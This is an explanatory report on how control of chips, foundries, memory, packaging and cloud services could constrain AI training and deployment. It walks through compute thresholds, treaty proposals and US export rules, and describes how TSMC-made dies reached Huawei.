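# Compute chokepoints in AI governance: what control of clouds, chips and foundries can and cannot constrain

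## What lies between an AI developer and its computing power?

Compute is the computing power behind artificial intelligence, meaning the chips and the calculations that run on them. Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, need so much compute that every developer depends on a long chain of other companies. At some stages of that chain, called chokepoints, one or two companies do nearly all the work, and a customer they refuse will struggle to find an alternative. The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Since then, governments and researchers have asked what else control of the hardware could achieve, and whether it can restrain the building of models, their use, or both.

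### From lithography machine to data centre

The B300 is an AI chip, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that the American company Nvidia sells for data centres. To make its circuits, a lithography machine projects patterns of light onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, layer after layer. Finer patterns fit more transistors, the switches that do the calculating, onto the chip. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with it. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), and ASML reports 5,100 suppliers in its *Strategic report* for 2025. A Chinese startup has shown a prototype of one part, the light source, but the specialists quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt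 that China can produce a viable machine within a decade.

ASML's customers include the foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies have designed. The largest foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes the B300. Estimates of TSMC's market share depend on how the market is defined. The market research firm Counterpoint Research gives it 75 per cent of the pure foundry business in the third quarter of 2026, against 6 per cent for Samsung and 5 per cent for China's SMIC. TrendForce put its share at 72.5 per cent a quarter earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). IDC (2026) expected 44 per cent for the year, using a wider definition that includes companies manufacturing their own designs. None of these figures isolates AI chips, which need the newest manufacturing processes, where the research group Epoch AI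 puts TSMC's share at about 90 per cent. TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99 per cent of the world's AI chips use its technology, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*.

The processor needs fast memory beside it, or it would spend much of its time waiting for data. This is called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and is made of stacked memory chips. The B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it. Three companies make nearly all HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 and Micron 18 (the figures are rounded). Memory has also become the most expensive part of an AI chip, making up about two thirds of the component cost by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

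For leading AI chips, the next step is to join the processor and memory using TSMC's own method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). It sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot make the connections dense enough. TSMC therefore controls two stages of the chain, fabrication and packaging. The processor leaves the foundry line roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipment. Four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) take most of the world's CoWoS capacity. One Epoch AI estimate puts their share at 80 to 85 per cent and another at over 90 per cent. They used only about 12 per cent of advanced processor wafers in 2025, since phones and personal computers also use those wafers.

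Nvidia designs and sells chips but owns no foundry, and it relies on specialised design software from a handful of vendors. The OECD cites an estimate that Nvidia has over 80 per cent of the market for GPUs used in AI. Its share of all AI computing power is lower, a little over 60 per cent according to Epoch AI, because Google and Amazon run large numbers of their own chips, which are not GPUs.

Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro build the chips into machines with processors, networking and cooling. A data centre operator then installs the machines. Installation took the American cloud company CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. Many of these operators are compute providers, also called cloud providers, which own data centres and rent out the chips inside.

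Ownership at this stage is concentrated, though less so than manufacturing. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and any they rent abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Some AI developers, such as Google DeepMind, belong to companies that own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use.

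### Building a model and running it

Training is the computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. It includes later rounds of reinforcement learning, which adjust the weights by rewarding good outputs. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs, which anyone with a copy of the weights can do. Deployment is putting the model into use by the developer's own staff or by customers. It consists of inference plus the service around it, such as the user interface and login controls.

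A B300 can be used for training or inference, but a single training job needs far more chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips to run, whereas training such a model takes thousands or tens of thousands working together. Inference still uses most of the world's AI compute, because people ask for so many outputs. Amazon's cloud business has said that inference makes up 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload. The balance is more even for a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between inference and research and development (R&D). Much of the R&D half goes on experiments rather than final training runs.

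"Cloud AI" can mean renting chips or buying access to a finished model. A customer that rents chips loads its own software and weights and decides what to run. A customer that buys access to a model sends in requests and receives outputs, but never holds the weights. The seller may be the developer or a cloud company. Microsoft's Azure service and Amazon's Bedrock, for example, both sell access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI shares in the revenue but has no operational control over the chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Counting the compute Microsoft uses to serve these models might raise OpenAI's total by around 25 per cent. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, a customer can rent chips from one company and run another company's model on them without the developer's involvement.

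### Measuring compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, while the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. The two are easy to confuse, but they differ in the same way as distance and speed.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both. It obliged American companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any cluster of chips in a single data centre able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. (The first figure is an example of a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies.) Dividing one by the other gives the time that a cluster just at the limit would need for a run just at the limit:

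10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real clusters do not reach their rated speed. If this one sustained 40 per cent of it, the run would take 29 days.

US export rules rate individual chips by another measure, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces those rules, multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

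2,000 × 8 = 16,000 TPP.

The chip performs about half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, and 1,000 × 16 is again 16,000. Multiplying by bit length therefore gives a chip about the same score whichever number format its maker advertises.

Researchers who count the world's chips often use the H100 as the unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of Google's seventh-generation chips as 2.3 million H100s, because each performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100. Like TPP, this measure is based on rated specifications, and two chips with the same score can differ in how much work they do in practice.

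### Why compute looks governable

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, still make the fullest general case for governing AI through its hardware. They start with the importance of compute. The amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, and more compute has reliably produced more capable models. They then compare compute with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once they are published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and the paper attributes four properties to them and their supply.

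Compute at this scale is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before counting networking and cooling, and its building needs permits and a large grid connection, though a satellite image of the building does not reveal which models run inside. Compute is also *excludable*, because anyone who wants to use a chip must have it or rent it from someone who does, and whoever has it can always disconnect the network or the power. It is *quantifiable*, since an inspector can count chips and look up their ratings, which nobody can do with a research team's talent. Finally, its *supply is concentrated* in the few firms described above, and the barriers to entry are very high. EUV lithography, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

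The paper describes three uses of compute in governance that rely on these properties. *Visibility* means knowing who is developing and deploying advanced AI. Cloud providers might have to report very large training runs, or states might keep an international register of AI chips. *Allocation* means changing who gets compute and for what, as governments already do when they subsidise computing time for universities. Changing allocation could in principle also slow the whole field down. *Enforcement* means responding when someone breaks a rule. Proposals range from cutting off a violator's access to compute, to building chips that cannot join a large cluster or that need the consent of several parties before a risky training run can start. The categories overlap, because refusing compute to a rule-breaker is both allocation and enforcement. The paper presents these mechanisms as possibilities,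 and its authors disagree about which would be desirable.

### A supplier's own terms and a government's order

Sastry and colleagues include decision-makers at companies as well as governments among the "policymakers" who might use compute in these ways. This broad definition suits a survey of options, but companies and governments draw their power from quite different sources.

A supplier has private authority over what it sells. It can choose its customers, set prices, write conditions into the contract and end the service if the customer breaks them. In 2026 xAI, an AI developer now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, agreed to rent an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic, a direct competitor, though it could have declined. This authority covers the supplier's own customers in any country, but no one else, and it is limited by the contracts the supplier has already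 signed. The supplier can also waive its terms whenever it has a business reason to.

A government can use its legal authority to forbid a sale, require a licence for it, or make a company report what its customers do. Its orders bind every supplier within its jurisdiction, whether or not the supplier agrees. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024. New American export controls then almost ended these sales, although Samsung is a South Korean company and was willing to continue. A government needs a statute to support such an order and some power over the company concerned, and a later government can withdraw the order, as happened with Executive Order 14110.

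A cloud provider closes an account in the same way whether it is enforcing its own terms of service or obeying a regulator, so the two cases can look identical to the customer. They differ in who made the decision, who can reverse it, and whether the customer can simply switch to another provider.

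## Is deployment or training easier to control through hardware?

Training and deployment both run on chips, so anyone who controls the chips might hope to restrain either. Some analysts of US export controls expect a chip shortage to limit how widely a country can use AI, but not to stop it from training a good model. Researchers who want an international halt to AI development believe almost the reverse, that governments could prevent the training of a dangerous model but would struggle to contain one that already existed.

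### The case for controlling deployment

No single author sets out every step of this argument, so the version below is a reconstruction:

1. A service to customers needs chips every day, so a supplier's refusal hurts it at once.
2. The service is visible, because its owner has to offer it to the public.
3. Access is revocable. A provider that rents out chips can close the account.
4. Training is finite. When a run ends the developer has the weights, and no later refusal takes them away.
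5. Training uses chips that the supplier has already delivered.
6. To the supplier, a training run looks like any other heavy load.
7. Frontier developers own their chips or have close financial ties to the company that supplies them, which will not want to refuse.
8. Hardware suppliers can therefore constrain deployment but not training.

The closest published answer is in Heim and Huang's *DeepSeek what the headlines miss*, written in January 2025 after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones. They write that it is "harder for export controls to affect individual training runs" than a whole ecosystem, and that limits on the best chips "can effectively constrain large-scale AI deployment". They argue that a country with few chips can still set aside enough for one important training run, but cannot serve everybody who wants to use the result. By their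 figures, AI companies typically spend 60 to 80 per cent of their compute on deployment, though Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025 was lower, at about half.

*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), by the American think tank RAND, compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but a competitor with ten factories can make far more at a lower cost. RAND put the US share of compute capacity at 77 per cent and China's at 12 per cent. If AI systems come to work as "virtual employees", these shares will largely determine how many each economy can employ.

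Neither source treats training as beyond control. Heim and Huang expect export controls to significantly damage Chinese frontier development if the next generation of models needs 100,000 chips. RAND estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and that the larger cluster would use more energy and be harder to engineer. Deployment also contributes to training, because developers use deployed models to generate data for later ones. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) adds that developers run many discarded experiments before a final training run, and these need chips too. These sources therefore support a weaker conclusion than step 8: a shortage of chips restricts deployment sooner and more surely than it restricts a single training run.

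The other premises vary in strength. Those about revocable access and delivered chips (3 and 5) describe the difference between renting and owning chips rather than between training and deployment. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a policy paper on rented compute, notes that a provider can restrict or shut off access "at any stage", which applies to a training run as much as to a chatbot. The cloud providers that rent compute to OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle interrupt either activity, whereas a company that sold chips to Google last year cannot.

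Visibility (2) depends on who runs the model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that inference on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, takes place in the cloud. Cloud providers could therefore track when a model's inference compute passed a threshold tied to its training compute. This check would be more intrusive than looking for large training runs, because the provider would have to learn something about what its customer was doing. It would also miss anyone running a copy on their own machines.

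The claim that training looks like any other load (6) is the weakest. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, so they need much faster connections than chips that answer separate requests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that monitoring tools can currently distinguish training from inference, although this may become harder as the two grow more alike. A chip seller with no access to the data centre can't observe either workload.

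There is some evidence that cloud providers have financial ties to AI developers. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission found that the largest cloud companies favoured firms they had invested in over smaller startups when chips were scarce (7). A provider with a stake in a developer has as little reason to stop it serving paying customers as to stop it training models. Providers are therefore unlikely to refuse service voluntarily in either case, though a government could order them to do so in both.

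Only continuity and finiteness (1 and 4) distinguish training from deployment. A supplier can interrupt a training run only while it lasts, but can interrupt a service for as long as the service needs the supplier's chips.

### The case for controlling training

The opposing argument also begins from the fact that training ends, but draws a different lesson from it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose researchers believe that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. In numbered form, the argument runs:

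1. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs.
2. Governments can find and monitor clusters of that size.
3. Running the finished model takes only a few GPUs.
4. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them, and nobody can prove to an outsider that every copy is gone.
5. Once a dangerous model exists, containing it therefore means controlling all the hardware that could run it, including small clusters.
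6. That is much harder than restricting training, so governments should prevent such a model from being trained at all.

The fourth premise would hold even if the developer wanted to cooperate. Ordinary training puts many copies of the weights on different chips and saves more copies, called checkpoints, along the way. A developer could also secretly extract the weights from supposedly secure hardware, more easily than an outside thief could. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A rival state would have no reason to believe an announcement that the model had been destroyed.

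Barnett defines a dangerous model broadly, as one that could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that would, or be modified into either kind. A system good at AI research would qualify even if it were otherwise harmless. To contain such a system, a government would have to detect forbidden work on chips that were also doing permitted work, or verify that chips ran only approved models.

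The regime Barnett has in mind comes from a draft treaty that Barnett wrote with colleagues at the same institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller ones would need no approval. Further training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

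These limits are severe. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model of early 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the ceiling. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which, including this one, specify thresholds. The other three prohibit training only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

To enforce the ceiling, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility within 120 days. The chips could stay in private hands, but inspectors would monitor their use, using cameras, power measurements and eventually mechanisms built into the chips. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. It would restrict some AI research as well, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers do more with the permitted compute.

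The figure of 16 comes partly from arithmetic. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. If 16 of them sustain half their rated speed, they perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second, and the time they need to reach the lower threshold is:

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 6.25 × 10⁵ seconds, or about a week.

An undeclared cluster of this size would take a hundred times as long, about two years, to reach the banned level. It could therefore do small training runs but would be poorly suited to a prohibited one.

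The limit also has to allow for what inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect finding them to be quite difficult below 100. These are judgements, because nobody has yet tried such a search.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models. They think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an old one for dangerous research. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. They accept that no treaty could stop people from using these models, and aim only to prevent large modifications.

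This plan would need two rival governments to act together, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. A foundry, chip designer or cloud company could not impose it through its own terms of sale. So even if training is technically easier to restrict than deployment, that does not mean anyone now has the authority to restrict it.

### One copy and a mass service

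The gap between training a model and running it is easy to check for a single copy. The weights of the largest open-weight models come to about 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes, according to Barnett. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen have:

16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes.

That is enough for the weights, with 280 gigabytes left for the data the model keeps while it works. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Four of the newer B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, would also hold the weights. The training cluster in Barnett's comparison has between 625 and 6,250 times as many chips as the sixteen that hold the result. (This assumes that closed frontier models are about as large as the biggest open ones, which their developers do not disclose.)

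Sixteen H100s are also the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, so even their strict proposal would let someone run a private copy of a model this large. Two of the looser proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would start regulating clusters at 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ operations per second. Counting 16-bit operations, that is roughly 100 or 1,000 H100s, enough to run several copies or several dozen.

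Serving the public is a different matter. The figures in this example are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements. Suppose that 300 million people use a service, that 1 per cent of them are waiting for an answer at the busiest moment, and that one sixteen-chip copy can answer 500 people at once:

300,000,000 × 0.01 = 3,000,000 people waiting

3,000,000 ÷ 500 = 6,000 copies

6,000 × 16 = 96,000 chips.

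If each copy could answer only 100 people at once, the service would need 480,000 chips. On either assumption, a mass service needs about as many chips as a large training run, or several times more, and it needs them every day. It could not run on a rack of equipment in a rented office. But its operator can spread the copies over many buildings and countries because they don't need to communicate with each other, whereas the chips in a training run usually have to work as one machine.

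Even a single copy may be a substantial capability. On the same assumption, its owner could hold 500 conversations at once, or run 500 automated agents, for their own use. Someone with less suitable hardware might still run the model, but slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore distinguishes being able to run a model at all from being able to run it efficiently. Controls on data centre chips could still be useful if consumer hardware were too slow for the intended use.

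### Different deployments and different targets

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "deployment". Heim and Huang mainly mean a service for large numbers of users, while Barnett is worried about one copy reaching someone who would misuse it. Heim and Huang draw this distinction themselves in a footnote, where they write that a shortage of compute could be a serious barrier to mass surveillance but matters less for "single-user applications".

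*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, of which Lennart Heim was also a lead author, draws the same distinction in a section on whether to regulate development or deployment, and argues for acting before deployment. Sastry and colleagues expect any regulation of frontier AI to cover deployment, as product regulation does in most industries, but they give two reasons why this would not protect against the most severe risks.

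Regulators could not reliably find every deployment of a model, because running a copy takes little compute and people can share weights online or steal them through hacking or an insider. The thieves might be criminals or hostile states, whom legal penalties would hardly deter. Even a small deployment may do disproportionate harm. For example, a single user who obtained the design for a new pathogen could send it around the world. A model that its developer used only internally could also be dangerous, perhaps more so, because it might have access to private code and even its own weights.

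They conclude that regulators must also supervise development, and that compute is probably the most practical input to track. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly controls the ingredients of weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

Sastry and colleagues see some use in controlling inference through compute providers, who could help a regulator identify the largest users and quickly shut down an offending system, much as hosting companies take down illegal websites. Smaller deployments are harder to govern this way, especially since engineers can often compress a model to run on cheaper hardware. A little extra training can also remove a model's safety behaviour.

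The two sides also have different goals. For an American official worried about China, a control succeeds if it leaves China with fewer chips, higher costs and a smaller AI industry, even if one Chinese company still produces an excellent model. Barnett is trying to prevent an event that must not happen even once, so a policy that delays most developers but misses one has failed.

Cutting off a domestic laboratory's customers would hurt its revenue, but the laboratory could still use the model internally and train the next one as long as it had chips. The government can also give the laboratory orders directly, without going through its chip suppliers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US letter that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to two of its models.

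A small group planning an attack does not need a training cluster or a public service. If it already has the model's weights and sixteen suitable chips, a foundry or major cloud company cannot stop it from running the model by refusing to supply it. The developer can refuse access if the group can reach the model only through the developer's service. Hardware policy can do little directly to stop such a group, and would mainly help by limiting which models exist for the group to obtain.

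### What would decide between them

Neither argument is right about all models and all targets. Which applies in a given case depends largely on four questions.

- How much inference does the feared use require? Recent models often perform better when they spend more compute on each problem. If dangerous work needed thousands of chips for every user, possession of the weights would be much less useful. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that a rapid shift of this kind would make open weights, and the theft of closed ones, less important. It would also undermine rules based on training compute, because a model trained below the threshold could make up the difference when it ran. The consequences are less clear if developers instead use the extra inference inside their laboratories to train better models. Barnett agrees that heavy inference might be possible only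 on large clusters that governments already monitored. At the other extreme, if a few chips suffice, control of training is worth far more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that restricting inference may be feasible, though very difficult, for a model that needs more than 64 leading chips.

- Who holds the weights? While the developer keeps them, it and its cloud providers can stop a user. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models as they run, and finds that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use. They work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not too capable. None is adequate against a determined state running the model itself. (These are one researcher's ratings. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed on five.) Open weights can escape the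 cloud providers' controls altogether. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise accepts that publication ends the developer's control, but maintains that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

- Will training remain large, concentrated and recognisable? If developers learn to train a frontier model across many small clusters with ordinary connections, the second premise of Barnett's argument fails. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by limiting the memory as well as the speed of unmonitored clusters, and by restricting research on distributed training. Their proposal to connect chips with slow cables, which would allow inference but not training, also depends on the algorithms of 2025.

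- Can anyone recognise a dangerous model before it exists? A developer or regulator can test a finished model and then decide whether to allow its deployment. A limit on training has to apply earlier, when nobody can confidently predict what the model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues say they would rather set limits by capability and use FLOP only because it is available as a proxy. Their ceiling would therefore stop some harmless models along with dangerous ones. They accept this cost, and would let the coalition's technical body authorise exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

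## What can foundries and their suppliers withhold?

A foundry can refuse to make a chip, and TSMC can also refuse to package one. The companies that equip foundries can withhold machines, spare parts and maintenance, and the three big memory makers can withhold high-bandwidth memory (HBM). All these refusals come months or years before the chip would have been used. They limit how much compute a customer will have later, and a foundry has to decide whether to refuse knowing little more than the order and the design.

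### What an order reveals

A foundry knows which manufacturing process an order uses, how many wafers the customer wants, who is paying, and roughly how many transistors fit on each die, the rectangle of silicon that becomes one chip or part of one. The industry labels processes in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number generally means denser transistors.

It is harder to know how powerful the finished product will be. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, gives several reasons. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and performance is difficult to judge even with the file open. The customer may also send the dies elsewhere for packaging, where another company can join several modest ones into a single powerful product. Suppose each die has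 40 billion transistors:

2 × 40 billion = 80 billion transistors.

In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. Neither die would have reached that level by itself. BIS later found that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed its performance limits. It now prefers two facts that a customer cannot easily misstate: the manufacturing process, which the foundry can verify immediately, and the transistor count, which the foundry and the packaging company can check together.

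None of this identifies the eventual user, who may be several sales down the chain. HBM strongly suggests that a chip is meant for a data centre, but doesn't show whether the buyer will use it for training or inference. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. TSMC could not have spotted the diversion from the orders, because they came from Nvidia, an American customer in good standing.

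### Whose law reaches a Taiwanese factory?

The United States claims authority over TSMC's output through the foreign direct product rule. It has two tests, and a chip made abroad needs an American licence if it meets both:

1. The chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or it comes from a plant in which a major component is itself such a product.
2. The chip is going to a destination, or to a company, that the rule covers.

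The US foreign direct product rule can apply even when the seller, the buyer and the factory are all foreign. Nearly every advanced chip meets the rule's technology test because, according to BIS, nobody can produce such chips without American technology, software and tools. In October 2022 the version of the rule for AI chips covered shipments to China. BIS extended it to several dozen more countries a year later, and it now applies to destinations worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the rule of November 2026 left that scope in place. A separate version covers certain companies on the Entity List, BIS's register of firms that need a licence to receive American goods.

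In December 2024 BIS wrote further versions for chipmaking equipment and added controls on HBM, which allowed an American agency to end a South Korean company's memory sales to China. Foreign companies obey because they depend on American machines, software and customers. Some may do more than the law requires. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* reports that one commenter on the 2022 controls warned that foreign firms unsure of the rules would "over-comply" by refusing legitimate trade.

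To restrict lithography exports, the United States has relied largely on its allies' laws. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. Since September 2023 it has also required licences for the more advanced of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that uses a longer wavelength. It added two earlier DUV models in 2024. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Each government decides its own licence applications and can approve a sale that the United States would refuse.

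Taiwan has the most direct authority over TSMC because it needs no American component to justify an order. It added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted customers in June 2025. Chen (2026) reports in *Taiwan reportedly weighs tougher AI chip export curbs* that a year later Taiwan was considering much tougher limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, closer to the American ones.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

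The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered matching dies in its own name. It denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and notified the American authorities.

Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS reported in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and Huawei had all of them. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China also writes of "millions". Huawei's next chip, the 910C, combines two such dies:

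2,000,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000,000 chips.

RAND estimates that 300,000 of these chips might match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. At that ratio, the stock would be equivalent to about 333,000 B200s, before losses in packaging. Barnett's larger figure for a frontier training cluster was 100,000 GPUs, so one disguised customer had obtained enough silicon for several such clusters, provided that Huawei could get the memory to go with it.

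In November 2024 the US government reportedly ordered TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List, and issued the due diligence rule the same week. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more, but none of these measures recovered the dies.

### Guilty until shown otherwise

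Before 2025 a foundry could largely take a customer's word about a chip's performance. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes foundries' difficulty in detecting false statements. The due diligence rule now requires a foundry or packaging company to presume that a logic chip (one that calculates, as opposed to a memory chip) is a restricted data centre chip if it comes from a process of 16/14 nm or below, or uses a non-planar transistor, the three-dimensional kind found in modern processors. The law firm WSGR notes that this presumption originally meant a licence was required for export to any country.

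The restricted category covers data centre chips rated at 4,800 TPP or more, such as the H100 at 16,000, and some less powerful but denser chips. Most chips made with these processes go into phones, computers and network equipment and fall far below that threshold, so the rule gave foundries three ways to rebut the presumption.

The first depends on who designed the chip. BIS published a list of 33 *approved* designers, among them Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. If one of them attests that a chip is below the performance limits, the foundry may accept this. *Authorised* designers get the same treatment temporarily. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and agree to let the foundry report on them to BIS every quarter. They originally had until April 2026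 to apply for full approval, but BIS (2026) extended the deadline to 31 December. An applicant can then remain authorised for 180 days.

The second way is for the foundry to package the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attest that the finished product is under the transistor limit, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. The basic limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package, so a customer can't get under it by ordering two smaller dies and joining them later. The third way is the same, except that one of 24 approved packaging companies packages the chip and attests to the count.

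For authorised designers, the foundry must also complete a know-your-customer (KYC) form covering the customer's identity and ownership. The questions include whether the designer appears to be a legitimate business, whether any party is on a government screening list, whether a freight company is listed as the final destination, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. The answers might well expose a shell company, but they would not show what a real company's customers intended to do with the chips.

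For much of 2025 and 2026 it was unclear how far the rule applied. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement in another regulation of January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that regulation. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China complained that this left doubt over whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. Huawei had been supplied by a similar route. He urged BIS to confirm that the rule still stood.

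### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mainly about Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, but it also narrows the ways to rebut the presumption. It formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement. It again ties licences to particular destinations and to the location of a company's headquarters, and adds Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to those destinations because of the risk of diversion.

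A designer that is based in any of these places, or whose ultimate parent is, can no longer use the two methods based on counting transistors. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in a South Korean trade daily, describes the scheme BIS wanted to stop, in which a Chinese-funded company sets up in Southeast Asia, splits a design so that each piece stays under the limit, and orders the pieces from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry.

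| Way to rebut the presumption | Chinese designer before 19 November | Chinese designer since | Singaporean designer since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised designer attests to performance | Closed | Closed | Open if BIS approves the designer |
| Foundry packages the chip and attests to transistor count | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Approved packaging company attests to transistor count | Open | Closed | Closed |

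Companies headquartered in China cannot become approved designers, so they can no longer rebut the presumption. Even a Chinese chip for a car or a camera needs a licence if it uses one of these processes, unless another exception covers it. The change also affects legitimate smaller firms. According to 이, these were the main users of the two transistor-count methods, and South Korea's foundries and packaging companies fear losing the work.

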